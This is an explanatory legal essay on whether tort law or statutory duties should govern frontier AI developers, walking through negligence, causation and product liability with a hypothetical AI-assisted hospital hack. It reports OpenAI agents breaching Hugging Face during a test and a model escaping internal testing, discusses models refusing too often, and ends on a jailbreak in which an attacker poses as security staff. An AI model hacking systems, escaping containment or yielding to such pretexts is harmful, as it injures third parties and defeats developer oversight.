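# Statutory duties or tort liability for frontier AI developers

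## The dispute and the legal ideas behind it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American law has two main ways to hold them accountable for dangerous conduct. Tort law, which is civil law made mostly by judges, lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. A statutory duty is an obligation set by legislation, such as a requirement to test a model before release, and a company can violate it before anyone is harmed. Several states have enacted such duties for frontier developers, and Congress has debated a federal version. The dispute is over whether tort law makes these statutes unnecessary.

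The dispute became a national political issue in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to slow down and on governments to help make safety standards binding. David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March and still chair of the President's science advisory council, replied that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to what they wanted in return, including an approval process that would supersede product liability. On this view, liability and market pressure already discipline the industry. Sacks also thought the alarm was overblown, calling it "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers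 to ensure their tech is safe*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the same position before the House Financial Services Committee on September 15. He testified that the best way to guarantee safety is that "the creators are liable for what ..." (quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). In a television interview a week later, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for a July breach in which the company's agents hacked into Hugging Face during a test (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Most of the testimony was aimed at stopping Congress from exempting developers from liability, which leaves open whether Congress should also give them new duties. But according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, both officials hold that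 existing liability law would be more effective than new rules.

Senators of both parties were meanwhile drafting new rules. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that, under a mechanism under discussion, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The secretary could do either before anyone was injured. It was still unclear what would count as "reasonable".

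The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thought that Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale had set up a false choice between liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is a reason not to regulate them. He points out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and would not be safe without regulation at several levels. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, drugs and financial services, where government standards, verification and incident investigation exist alongside liability.

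The comparison with aviation shows that statutory duties and tort liability can coexist, but it doesn't alone prove that AI needs both. Marcus also says that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation, which overstates the case because people already sue AI companies under general law.

### What a tort suit is

A tort suit begins when an injured person, the plaintiff, files a complaint in a civil court against the person or company that allegedly caused the injury. After a death, the family or the estate can sue. A business can sue over damage to its property, and people with similar injuries can sometimes join in a class action. Plaintiffs do not need permission from a prosecutor or an agency. Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of whatever they win, which allows people who could not pay by the hour to sue, but also means that small losses often go unlitigated.

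The plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed a legal duty, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", well below the standard in a criminal trial. A judge can dismiss the case at the outset if the alleged facts would not amount to a legal wrong even if true. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Someone suing an AI developer may see the company's internal test results for the first time at this stage. Most cases settle before trial.

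A plaintiff who wins usually receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. If the defendant acted maliciously or with reckless disregard for others, many states also allow punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, which is the only part of tort law that can operate before the harm occurs. But judges grant injunctions sparingly, generally when money would not be an adequate remedy, and plaintiffs must show that they themselves are threatened with injury. A general fear that a model is dangerous would not normally be enough.

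### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A driver who reads a text message, runs a red light and hits a cyclist is negligent. If the driver is paying attention but hits the cyclist because a well-maintained tire bursts without warning, the driver is not liable in negligence, even though the cyclist is just as badly hurt. The court judges the driver's conduct, and the injury alone does not show that the conduct was careless.

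Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. If a rung snaps on a new ladder, the person who falls can sue the manufacturer even if they never dealt with the company. The defect may be in that one ladder, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. Whether an AI model is a "product" is contested in American courts. European legislators have settled the question for software generally. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, standalone software counts as a product there and is subject to strict liability.

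Under strict liability, a defendant is liable whether or not it was careless. A construction firm that cracks the foundations of the house next door while blasting rock has to pay for the repair, even if it took every precaution. American courts reserve this standard for a small group of unusually dangerous activities and for some product cases. A ladder maker with excellent quality control is still liable if a defective rung injures someone, but a claim about the ladder's design usually depends on whether the design was reasonable, which brings it close to negligence. Strict liability is therefore a standard that applies in some product liability cases and in a few cases of other types.

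Two proposals before Congress show how the liability standard can decide a case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' hacking capabilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records despite good controls. Under the senators' approach, which resembles negligence, the hospital would lose its case if the developer's limits were reasonable. Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, so reasonable limits would not be a defense.

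Both proposals, however, concern liability for harm that a model has already caused. A statutory duty to test is a different kind of instrument.

### A suit after harm and a duty before it

Suppose a developer about to release a new model has a test that would show whether the model gives usable help to someone making a biological weapon. The company skips the test because it takes three weeks and a rival is about to launch. The model would give that help, but nobody who intends harm asks for it before the company retires the model a year later.

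Under tort law, the company is not liable, because carelessness that injures nobody gives nobody a claim for damages. Without a plaintiff there is no discovery, so the public may never learn that the company skipped the test. If a second developer skips the same test and an attacker uses its model to cause harm, the claims could exceed everything that developer owns, even though it was no more careless than the first.

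A statutory duty to run the test would treat the two companies alike, because each would have broken the law on the day of release. The state could seek a civil penalty, which is paid to the government rather than to a victim, or an injunction requiring the test while it could still help prevent harm. The state can do this only if it learns of the violation, so testing duties tend to come with duties to disclose.

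Defenders of tort law answer that the lucky developer did not know it would be lucky. If its managers had expected the company to pay for any harm the model caused, they would have had reason to run the test to protect the company, without a legislator choosing the test for them. The threat of a suit can change behavior even when no one sues. It works best where the company could pay the full damages and the victims could trace their injuries back to it. Both conditions would hold for a faulty AI bookkeeping tool, but they might fail in a biological attack, because the losses might far exceed the company's assets and investigators might never connect the weapon to a conversation with a model.

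A developer may also be unlucky, passing every test on the statutory list and then releasing a model that hurts people in a way the legislators never considered. It has complied with the testing statute, but the injured can still sue unless that statute also displaces tort claims. Legislators have to name the precautions in advance, or describe them so loosely that somebody must fill in the details later, whereas a jury considers the actual accident after it has happened.

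### Three questions in one

Much of the argument in autumn 2026 was at cross-purposes because people were answering different questions.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Hawley raised the idea of opening the courts to anyone harmed by AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought people could already sue. Lawyers are less sure that current law covers such harm. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage done by a rogue agent or on how careful a developer has to be, and part of the blame may lie with the customer who deployed the agent. Stanciuc adds that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. A negligence claim needs no such proof, so this gap is narrower than it may sound. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for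 a human while "no one could be liable under current law". His warning applies most strongly where everybody took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, is more pessimistic about lawsuits in general and observes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court.

Even if current law covered every such harm, the case of the lucky developer suggests that a statutory duty can add something, because it can reach conduct that has injured nobody. Litigation can also take a decade or more, as Marcus said at the 2023 hearing. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is powerful and that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. Bessent similarly worries about large AI companies capturing their regulators, and this is the best reason for preferring courts, which no single agency controls.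 Expertise is a problem for both courts and agencies. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that judges and state governments lack the technical knowledge to apply liability consistently, and that relying on tort law is premature while the field's norms are still forming. A blog post from the legal research institute LawAI responds that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation, and defends liability as the most suitable tool for many AI harms. Sharma doubts that either government or litigation is enough alone, and would license AI engineers much as states license doctors.

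Sacks's complaint was about an approval process that supersedes liability, so none of this bears directly on it. The objection is strong against a statute that cuts back tort claims, and much weaker against one that imposes duties but leaves those claims untouched.

Legislators could create a duty and leave injured people to enforce it, or they could give the job to an Attorney General or, as in the Senate draft, to the commerce secretary. An official can act without an injured client and can seek a remedy for the public. An official can also decline to act, for political reasons or for lack of staff, and then a private right to sue is more useful. The administration's conduct suggests that it sees some limits to waiting for plaintiffs. On October 9, Eastland reports, a new White House task force told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair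 any harm. Ordinary tort law does little to secure prompt disclosure to the government, because a case starts only when somebody sues.

### From SB 1047 to the federal talks

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined safety testing with a shutdown requirement, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, based on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois later passed its own law. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Hugging Face breach came in July, and the resignations, warnings and Senate negotiations came in September. By September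 29 the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, conceded that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Trahan published the liability draft on the same day that the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, unveiled a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The midterm elections followed on November 3. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members, but any bill they pass will have to survive the veto of a President who has said that existing powers are enough.

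## Legal analysis: what negligence law asks of an AI developer

Negligence is the part of tort law that most clearly applies to frontier developers today. It applies without new legislation because tort liability, which *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls "an ambient legal phenomenon", stays in force unless a statute removes it. No statute gives software a general exemption. A plaintiff must still prove duty, breach, causation and injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the breach in fact led to the harm and that the link between them is close enough for a court to recognize (proximate cause).

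Suppose a developer offers a capable new model online. A stranger opens an account and uses the model to find a flaw in the network of a group of six hospitals and write malware that exploits it. The hospitals' computers go down for eleven days. An ambulance carrying a stroke patient has to drive an extra forty minutes, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The hospital group pays to rebuild its systems. A laundry company that washes the hospitals' linen loses most of its income. The police never identify the attacker, so the patient, the hospital group and the laundry company sue the developer. The developer had not tested the model's hacking ability before release and did not watch accounts for signs of an attack.

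### Duty

A judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, and the patient has a strong case on this element. American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research organization RAND for developers and policymakers, finds that this duty covers AI developers by default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that companies owe the duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The patient therefore doesn't need a contract with the developer, or even to have heard of it.

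The developer's best argument is that courts make exceptions for ordinary commerce. A car dealer has no duty to check that a buyer holds a valid license, even though some buyers will drive badly. Courts have been stricter about unusually dangerous things. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against a third party stealing it and using it to kill. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) relies on that case in discussing stolen models. The case fits the hospital attack less well, because the developer released its model on purpose. Still, a model that can break into a hospital by itself is harder to compare with a car than one that only helps people write code, and a judge who saw that difference would probably let the patient's claim proceed.

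Some in the industry want a blanket exception for general models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only specific applications should create liability, never the models they are built on. Ramakrishnan considers this position indefensible, and it has little support in existing doctrine where the injury is physical.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A jury usually decides whether the developer took reasonable care. The best-known way to frame the question comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The defendant owes the precaution when

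B < P × L

If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the relevant P is the amount by which the probability falls.

Suppose that hacking tests, a filter for attack requests and a team to review suspicious accounts would together have cost the developer $5 million. Suppose also that a major attack on a hospital group does $1 billion of harm, counting deaths, injuries, damaged equipment and lost business. Whether the developer was negligent to omit these precautions then depends on how much they would have reduced the chance of such an attack.

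| Fall in the probability of an attack | Expected harm avoided | Result when the precautions cost $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $20 million | Negligent to omit them |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | Negligent to omit them |
| 1 in 200 | $5 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | Not negligent |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | Not negligent |

Nobody can measure this probability with the precision the formula needs. A statistician would need about 600 comparable releases without a major attack to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below 1 in 200 per release. Frontier developers have made far fewer, and each model differs from the last. The patient's expert could honestly estimate 1 in 50 and the developer's expert 1 in 10,000, and the formula would give opposite answers. The loss is uncertain too. If the worst plausible attack would do $10 billion of harm, the break-even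 probability moves to 1 in 2,000.

The cost of precautions includes more than the developer's spending. A filter that blocks attackers may also stop a hospital's own security staff from using the model to find and repair the same flaw. If that lost work is worth $10 million, the precautions cost $15 million in total, and a fall of 1 in 100 no longer justifies them.

The patient can avoid much of this argument by pointing to a cheaper precaution, because a plaintiff only has to show that the developer left out something worth doing, not that its whole safety program was inadequate. An automatic alert for accounts that probe thousands of hospital computers in one night might cost $50,000. Even if it lowered the probability of a $1 billion harm by only 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. Uncertainty about rare catastrophes therefore matters little for cheap and obvious safeguards,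 and most for the expensive decisions at the center of the debate over catastrophic harm, such as delaying a release for months or never releasing the model.

Jurors do not normally work through such sums. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Fathom, an AI governance organization, lists likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions as factors for a court to consider, which is closer to what happens at trial. Jurors also know that the attack took place, which may make it seem more predictable than it was.

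Proving negligence is a separate difficulty. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group promoting a strict liability bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices. Discovery answers part of this objection, but the patient's lawyers may still have trouble finding someone to explain the documents. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best independent testers used to work at frontier developers, and some probably still hold shares in them. Their organizations also depend on the developers for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify against one.

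In the hospital case, the claim of breach is fairly strong because the developer did no testing for hacking and no monitoring. It would be much weaker against a developer that ran serious tests, recorded a low risk and released the model with ordinary safeguards.

### Industry custom and published safety frameworks

The developer might argue that its competitors took no greater precautions. Hand rejected that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges met a gale, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that sent other vessels to shelter. Only one tug line routinely supplied radios, but Hand's court still held the tugs liable. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

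Custom is more useful to plaintiffs than to defendants. If most developers test for hacking ability, a jury can treat a failure to test as strong evidence of negligence. If none of them do, the defendant can offer this as evidence that it acted reasonably, but the jury can still find that the whole industry was careless. The RAND primer concludes that safety-minded developers can raise the legal standard for their rivals by publishing good procedures and adopting them through industry bodies. But with only a handful of companies at the frontier, a few of them can also keep customary precautions weak, and a jury would then have to work out for itself what more they could have done.

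Suppose the developer had promised in its published safety framework to test every model for hacking ability, then skipped the test for this one. Most American courts would let the patient show the framework to the jury but would not treat it as the legal standard. A company is not automatically negligent when it breaks an internal rule that is stricter than the law requires. A minority of courts exclude internal rules from evidence for fear of discouraging companies from writing them.

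The framework would still be damaging evidence against the developer. It would show that the company knew of the risk and considered the test practical, leaving little room to argue that the attack was unforeseeable or the precaution too expensive. Rival developers' frameworks could help prove an industry custom. Ramakrishnan also suggests that developers' public safety commitments to governments may support a legal duty, because officials might have pressed harder for regulation without them. That would extend the usual doctrine, which requires the plaintiff to have relied on the promise. It also gives developers a reason to write vague promises, which leave a plaintiff nothing definite to enforce.

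Some states now require developers to publish these frameworks. Whether breaking such a statute proves negligence is a separate matter.

### Factual cause

The patient must also show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's negligence. This may be the weakest part of the case, because it requires proof about the choices of both the attacker and the developer.

The developer can argue that the attacker did not need its model, since a skilled criminal might have managed alone or used a competitor's product. If the attacker worked through the developer's servers, account logs may show that the model found the flaw and wrote the software. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the attacker could have run a private copy and left no such record. Victims sometimes will not know that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and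 colleagues point out about stolen bank logins.

The spread of capable models makes the problem worse, because a developer can more easily argue that its carelessness made no difference when there are more substitutes for its model. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model and that open Chinese models would do so within a year and a half.

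Even with perfect logs, the patient has to connect the attack to the precaution the developer left out. A developer that had run the hacking tests might have released the model anyway. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, has argued that strict liability would be better because the opacity of AI models will make this connection hard to prove.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a Navy hospital prescribed a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose. Judge Guido Calabresi allowed the inference that the overdose caused her disease, because the overdose was negligent for raising the risk of side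 effects and a side effect followed. The same reasoning would help the patient here. Failing to monitor accounts is careless because somebody may use one for an attack, which is what happened in this case.

These cases help less when nobody can identify the model. California addressed a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which allowed women injured by the drug DES to recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market share. But those makers had all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in ability and safeguards. The patient has a reasonable case on causation if there are good logs, but the claim will probably fail without them.

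### Crimes by third parties

Proximate cause limits liability to harm closely enough connected to the defendant's carelessness. The usual dispute is over whether a later event, called an intervening cause, relieves the defendant of responsibility. Older decisions often held that a deliberate crime did, so only the attacker would have been liable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct negligent.

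That rule favors the patient. Developers test for hacking ability because somebody might use a model to hack. The RAND primer noted in 2024 that public warnings and the precautions of leading companies would help prove foreseeability, while the novelty of the risks might count against it. The novelty argument has since weakened. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data, and in April Anthropic held back a powerful model because of its hacking ability.

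The gap remains because foreseeability is flexible. Some courts require misuse to be especially foreseeable, and others refuse these claims on policy grounds even when the crime was easy to foresee. States have split this way over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings, and the RAND primer says they may split over AI too. If the six hospitals were in different states, patients with identical injuries could get different results.

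The developer's liability would also depend heavily on what the model did. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner then robs a cryptocurrency wallet, and argues that the developer should not be liable merely for enabling the theft. If the hospital attacker had asked only ordinary programming questions, few judges would hold the developer liable. The claim would be much stronger if the model had searched the network and written the attack software.

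Even a plaintiff who wins may not recover all of their losses from the developer. In many states the jury divides fault among those responsible, and a defendant may have to pay only its own share. Suppose the patient's losses are $10 million and the jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the attacker, 10 percent on the hospital group for ignoring a security update and 20 percent on the developer. In a state that applies this rule strictly, the developer would owe $2 million, and nobody would pay the attacker's $7 million. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that new laws such as California's SB 53 do not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

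### Physical injury and purely economic loss

Negligence law most readily compensates harms like brain damage, so the patient easily satisfies the last element. Patients who were frightened but unhurt would usually recover no damages, because courts allow claims for purely emotional distress only in narrow circumstances.

The laundry has the weakest claim. Under the economic loss rule, a person who loses money without suffering bodily injury or property damage generally cannot recover it in negligence. In the classic case, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not use it during the repairs. The Supreme Court denied the charterer's claim because the dock had damaged somebody else's property. The laundry is in the same position because it had a contract with the hospitals, but the attack damaged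 nothing it owned.

The rule limits the claims that one careless act could create across a whole regional economy, though it can seem arbitrary. A hospital shutdown costs the laundry money, then the laundry's suppliers, then the shops where its unpaid workers buy groceries. Courts make exceptions where the parties had a special relationship, for example where the defendant invited the plaintiff to rely on its advice, but the laundry had no dealings with the developer.

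The hospital group falls in between. If the attack destroyed its scanners, it can claim for them and for the income it lost as a result. But malicious software often leaves the machines intact and scrambles the data on them, and courts have not settled whether that counts as property damage. If the group was a customer of the developer, their contract might limit the claim further. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses.

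This gap weakens deterrence as well as compensation. Suppose that $700 million of the $1 billion loss is lost business for which nobody can recover damages. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits then compares its $5 million precautions with $300 million of possible damages. It would have to expect the precautions to reduce the probability of the loss by about 1 in 60 before they paid for themselves, whereas a reduction of 1 in 200 would be enough for society as a whole.

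### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, offers the fullest defense of negligence as the basis of AI liability. Most scholars in the field would replace negligence or supplement it with something stricter, which he thinks is largely a mistake. He may also influence how judges see the subject, because the American Law Institute lists him among the participants in its project on civil liability for AI. The institute is a body of lawyers and judges, and courts often follow its summaries of the common law.

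Part of the argument for negligence is that it applies to careless conduct of any kind, while product liability generally applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. Negligence therefore covers two cases that product liability would not: a developer whose employee steals a dangerous model, and one whose model escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 before the Hugging Face breach.

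General-purpose models also bring benefits that their developers do not capture. For example, a model might answer questions about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse too often, and people with ordinary questions would lose useful information. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the answer was unreasonable.

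Ramakrishnan also argues that when a disaster would bankrupt a company, negligence may give it more reason to be careful than strict liability does. A company worth less than $1 trillion might, for example, be able to release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and so save it from bankruptcy. This works only if managers expect juries to recognize the difference, and the Hand formula gives the least guidance when it relies on estimates of such small probabilities.

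He accepts that negligence law has gaps and proposes that judges fill two of them. He would widen the duty of care for purely financial or emotional losses. Suppose a sales agent built on an AI model defrauds a customer because the developer failed to test it properly. The customer has lost only money, so under ordinary doctrine they have no negligence claim. The wider duty would require developers to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did the same. New York's highest court took a comparable step in 2023, when it allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider.

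The wider duty would not help the laundry, because it covers wrongs that the AI agent itself commits, and Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty not to enable fraud by other people. If the agent had attacked the hospitals on its own initiative, the hospital group might recover the cost of its response. The laundry's loss would still be one step further removed, and the courts would have to decide whether the new duty covered it.

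The other change is a malfunction doctrine. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, could go before a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Courts already let juries infer negligence from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests for a malfunction, including whether the conduct would be a serious legal wrong if a human did it and whether it violates the developer's intentions.

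In the hospital case, the patient could use this doctrine if the model had knowingly helped to attack a hospital against its developer's instructions. It would help little if the attacker had divided the work into harmless-looking requests, because the model would have done what its developer intended. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the doctrine would also leave the public knowing less about how developers behave, because plaintiffs who do not need to prove carelessness have less reason to look for evidence of it. He replies that it would be unfair to make injured people bear extra expense for the public's benefit, and that the prospect of punitive damages would still encourage them to investigate.

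### Decisions to release and the timing of judgment

Weil's main objection is that negligence cannot deal with a developer that takes every available precaution and releases a dangerous model anyway. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* makes the same argument, stating that under current law a plaintiff cannot treat "simply not building or deploying" a system as the reasonable precaution the defendant should have taken. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, similarly questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

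Ramakrishnan says Weil misreads the doctrine. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that a developer breached its duty by releasing a model. He also doubts that jurors would sympathize with a company that argued nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did.

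The drug case shows that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a product. But it sets a high bar because it concerns a product too harmful for anyone to use. A frontier model may be very useful to millions of people and disastrous in the hands of a few, and judges may hesitate to let a jury decide that such a model should never have been released. Weil would avoid the question by holding developers strictly liable.

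Others object to the timing. Fathom argues that non-expert judges and juries set the standard of care only after someone has been hurt, by which time the technology will have changed too much for the verdict to guide other companies. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a California policy report, treats the delay as an advantage because courts decide on a fuller record of evidence. LawAI has the better argument about common and limited harms, since the first few verdicts can inform many later decisions. Its argument is much less persuasive for a catastrophe, because the fuller record becomes available only after the harm that everyone wanted to prevent.

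### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's most important reservation about tort law, which also applies to strict liability, is that it can discourage developers from testing their models. A developer that tests a model and finds a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger. If someone is later hurt, that evidence can help the plaintiff prove causation and can justify punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive for decades, but they usually have a regulator that can require tests. The public depends on frontier developers to find out what their own models can do, so he considers liability without regulation "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

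In the hospital case, if the developer had tested the model, found that it could break into hospitals and released it anyway, the patient's lawyers could show the jury the test report. The developer might also prefer to publish the model's weights, because there would then be no account logs and a victim would struggle to trace an attack to the developer's model. But under negligence law, the added danger of publishing could be evidence of carelessness, which gives the developer some reason not to publish.

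The best reply is that ignorance is also risky. A jury may punish a company that avoided looking for problems, and a record of serious testing is the natural defense to a charge of carelessness. The RAND primer emphasizes that developers that take rigorous precautions reduce both the chance of harm and the chance that a court will hold them liable for it. Courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so fixing a problem afterward carries less legal risk than having recorded it beforehand.

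Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. In February 2025, before any American state had a law like SB 53, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one model had reached that point. The company published both findings despite the risk of liability. But published findings don't show which tests a company decided not to run, and Ramakrishnan's warning is based mainly on experience in other industries, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

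He considers correcting the incentive within tort law. A legislature could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms, or make directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent auditors. He doubts that these measures would be enough, because they take effect only after harm and a successful lawsuit. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower independent parties to check that they do.

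The RAND primer was more cautious, suggesting only that policymakers "may wish" to clarify liability or develop complementary regulation. It had already noted that a developer can lose no more than its total assets and that its leaders may dismiss a serious risk because of their own unusual beliefs, two weaknesses that lawsuits cannot easily fix. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that, if forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to tort law. That September, Ramakrishnan argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He writes in a footnote to the 2026 article that such capabilities are now emerging.

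## Legal analysis: product liability and strict liability

A negligence claim concerns how a developer behaved, while a product liability claim concerns what it sold. The patient injured in the hospital attack could bring both in one lawsuit. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, considers the focus on the product an advantage because a court can look for a flaw in the model without reconstructing what happened inside the company. She also thinks courts have adapted to comparable changes before. After cars arrived, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let injured people sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with. After the rise of mass production, judges made manufacturers liable for defective goods even when they had been careful, and the Second Restatement adopted that rule in 1965.

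Courts have since made much of product liability less strict. How much it would help the patient depends on the kind of defect.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design, and liability for such defects is strict. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. AI models will rarely have this kind of defect, because every customer normally uses the same weights. A claim might succeed if a botched update switched off the safety filter for one group of customers.

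A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, so it affects every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that isn't obvious. Most courts treat both much like negligence.

Warnings could protect somebody who relies on a chatbot for medical advice, but they would not have helped the patient, because the attacker wanted a dangerous model. The duty to warn can continue after release, however. Sharkey relies here on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that companies that made equipment without asbestos could be liable for not warning about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might have a similar duty once it learns that people are retraining the model to produce sexual images of children. The decision is narrower than her analogy, because it applied maritime law and covered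 equipment that needed the added part to work, whereas an image generator works without retraining.

Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Third Restatement, published in 1998, adopted a demanding version of the second test, in which the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product safer. According to Sharkey, most courts now use some form of risk-utility test, but few have adopted the Restatement's version.

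The burden of proof also varies. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, a plaintiff who shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This burden could decide a case about an AI model, where both sides may have little evidence.

### Safeguards that users can bypass

Suppose the hospital attacker used a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. He told the model that he worked for the hospitals' security team, and it found the flaw and wrote the malware.

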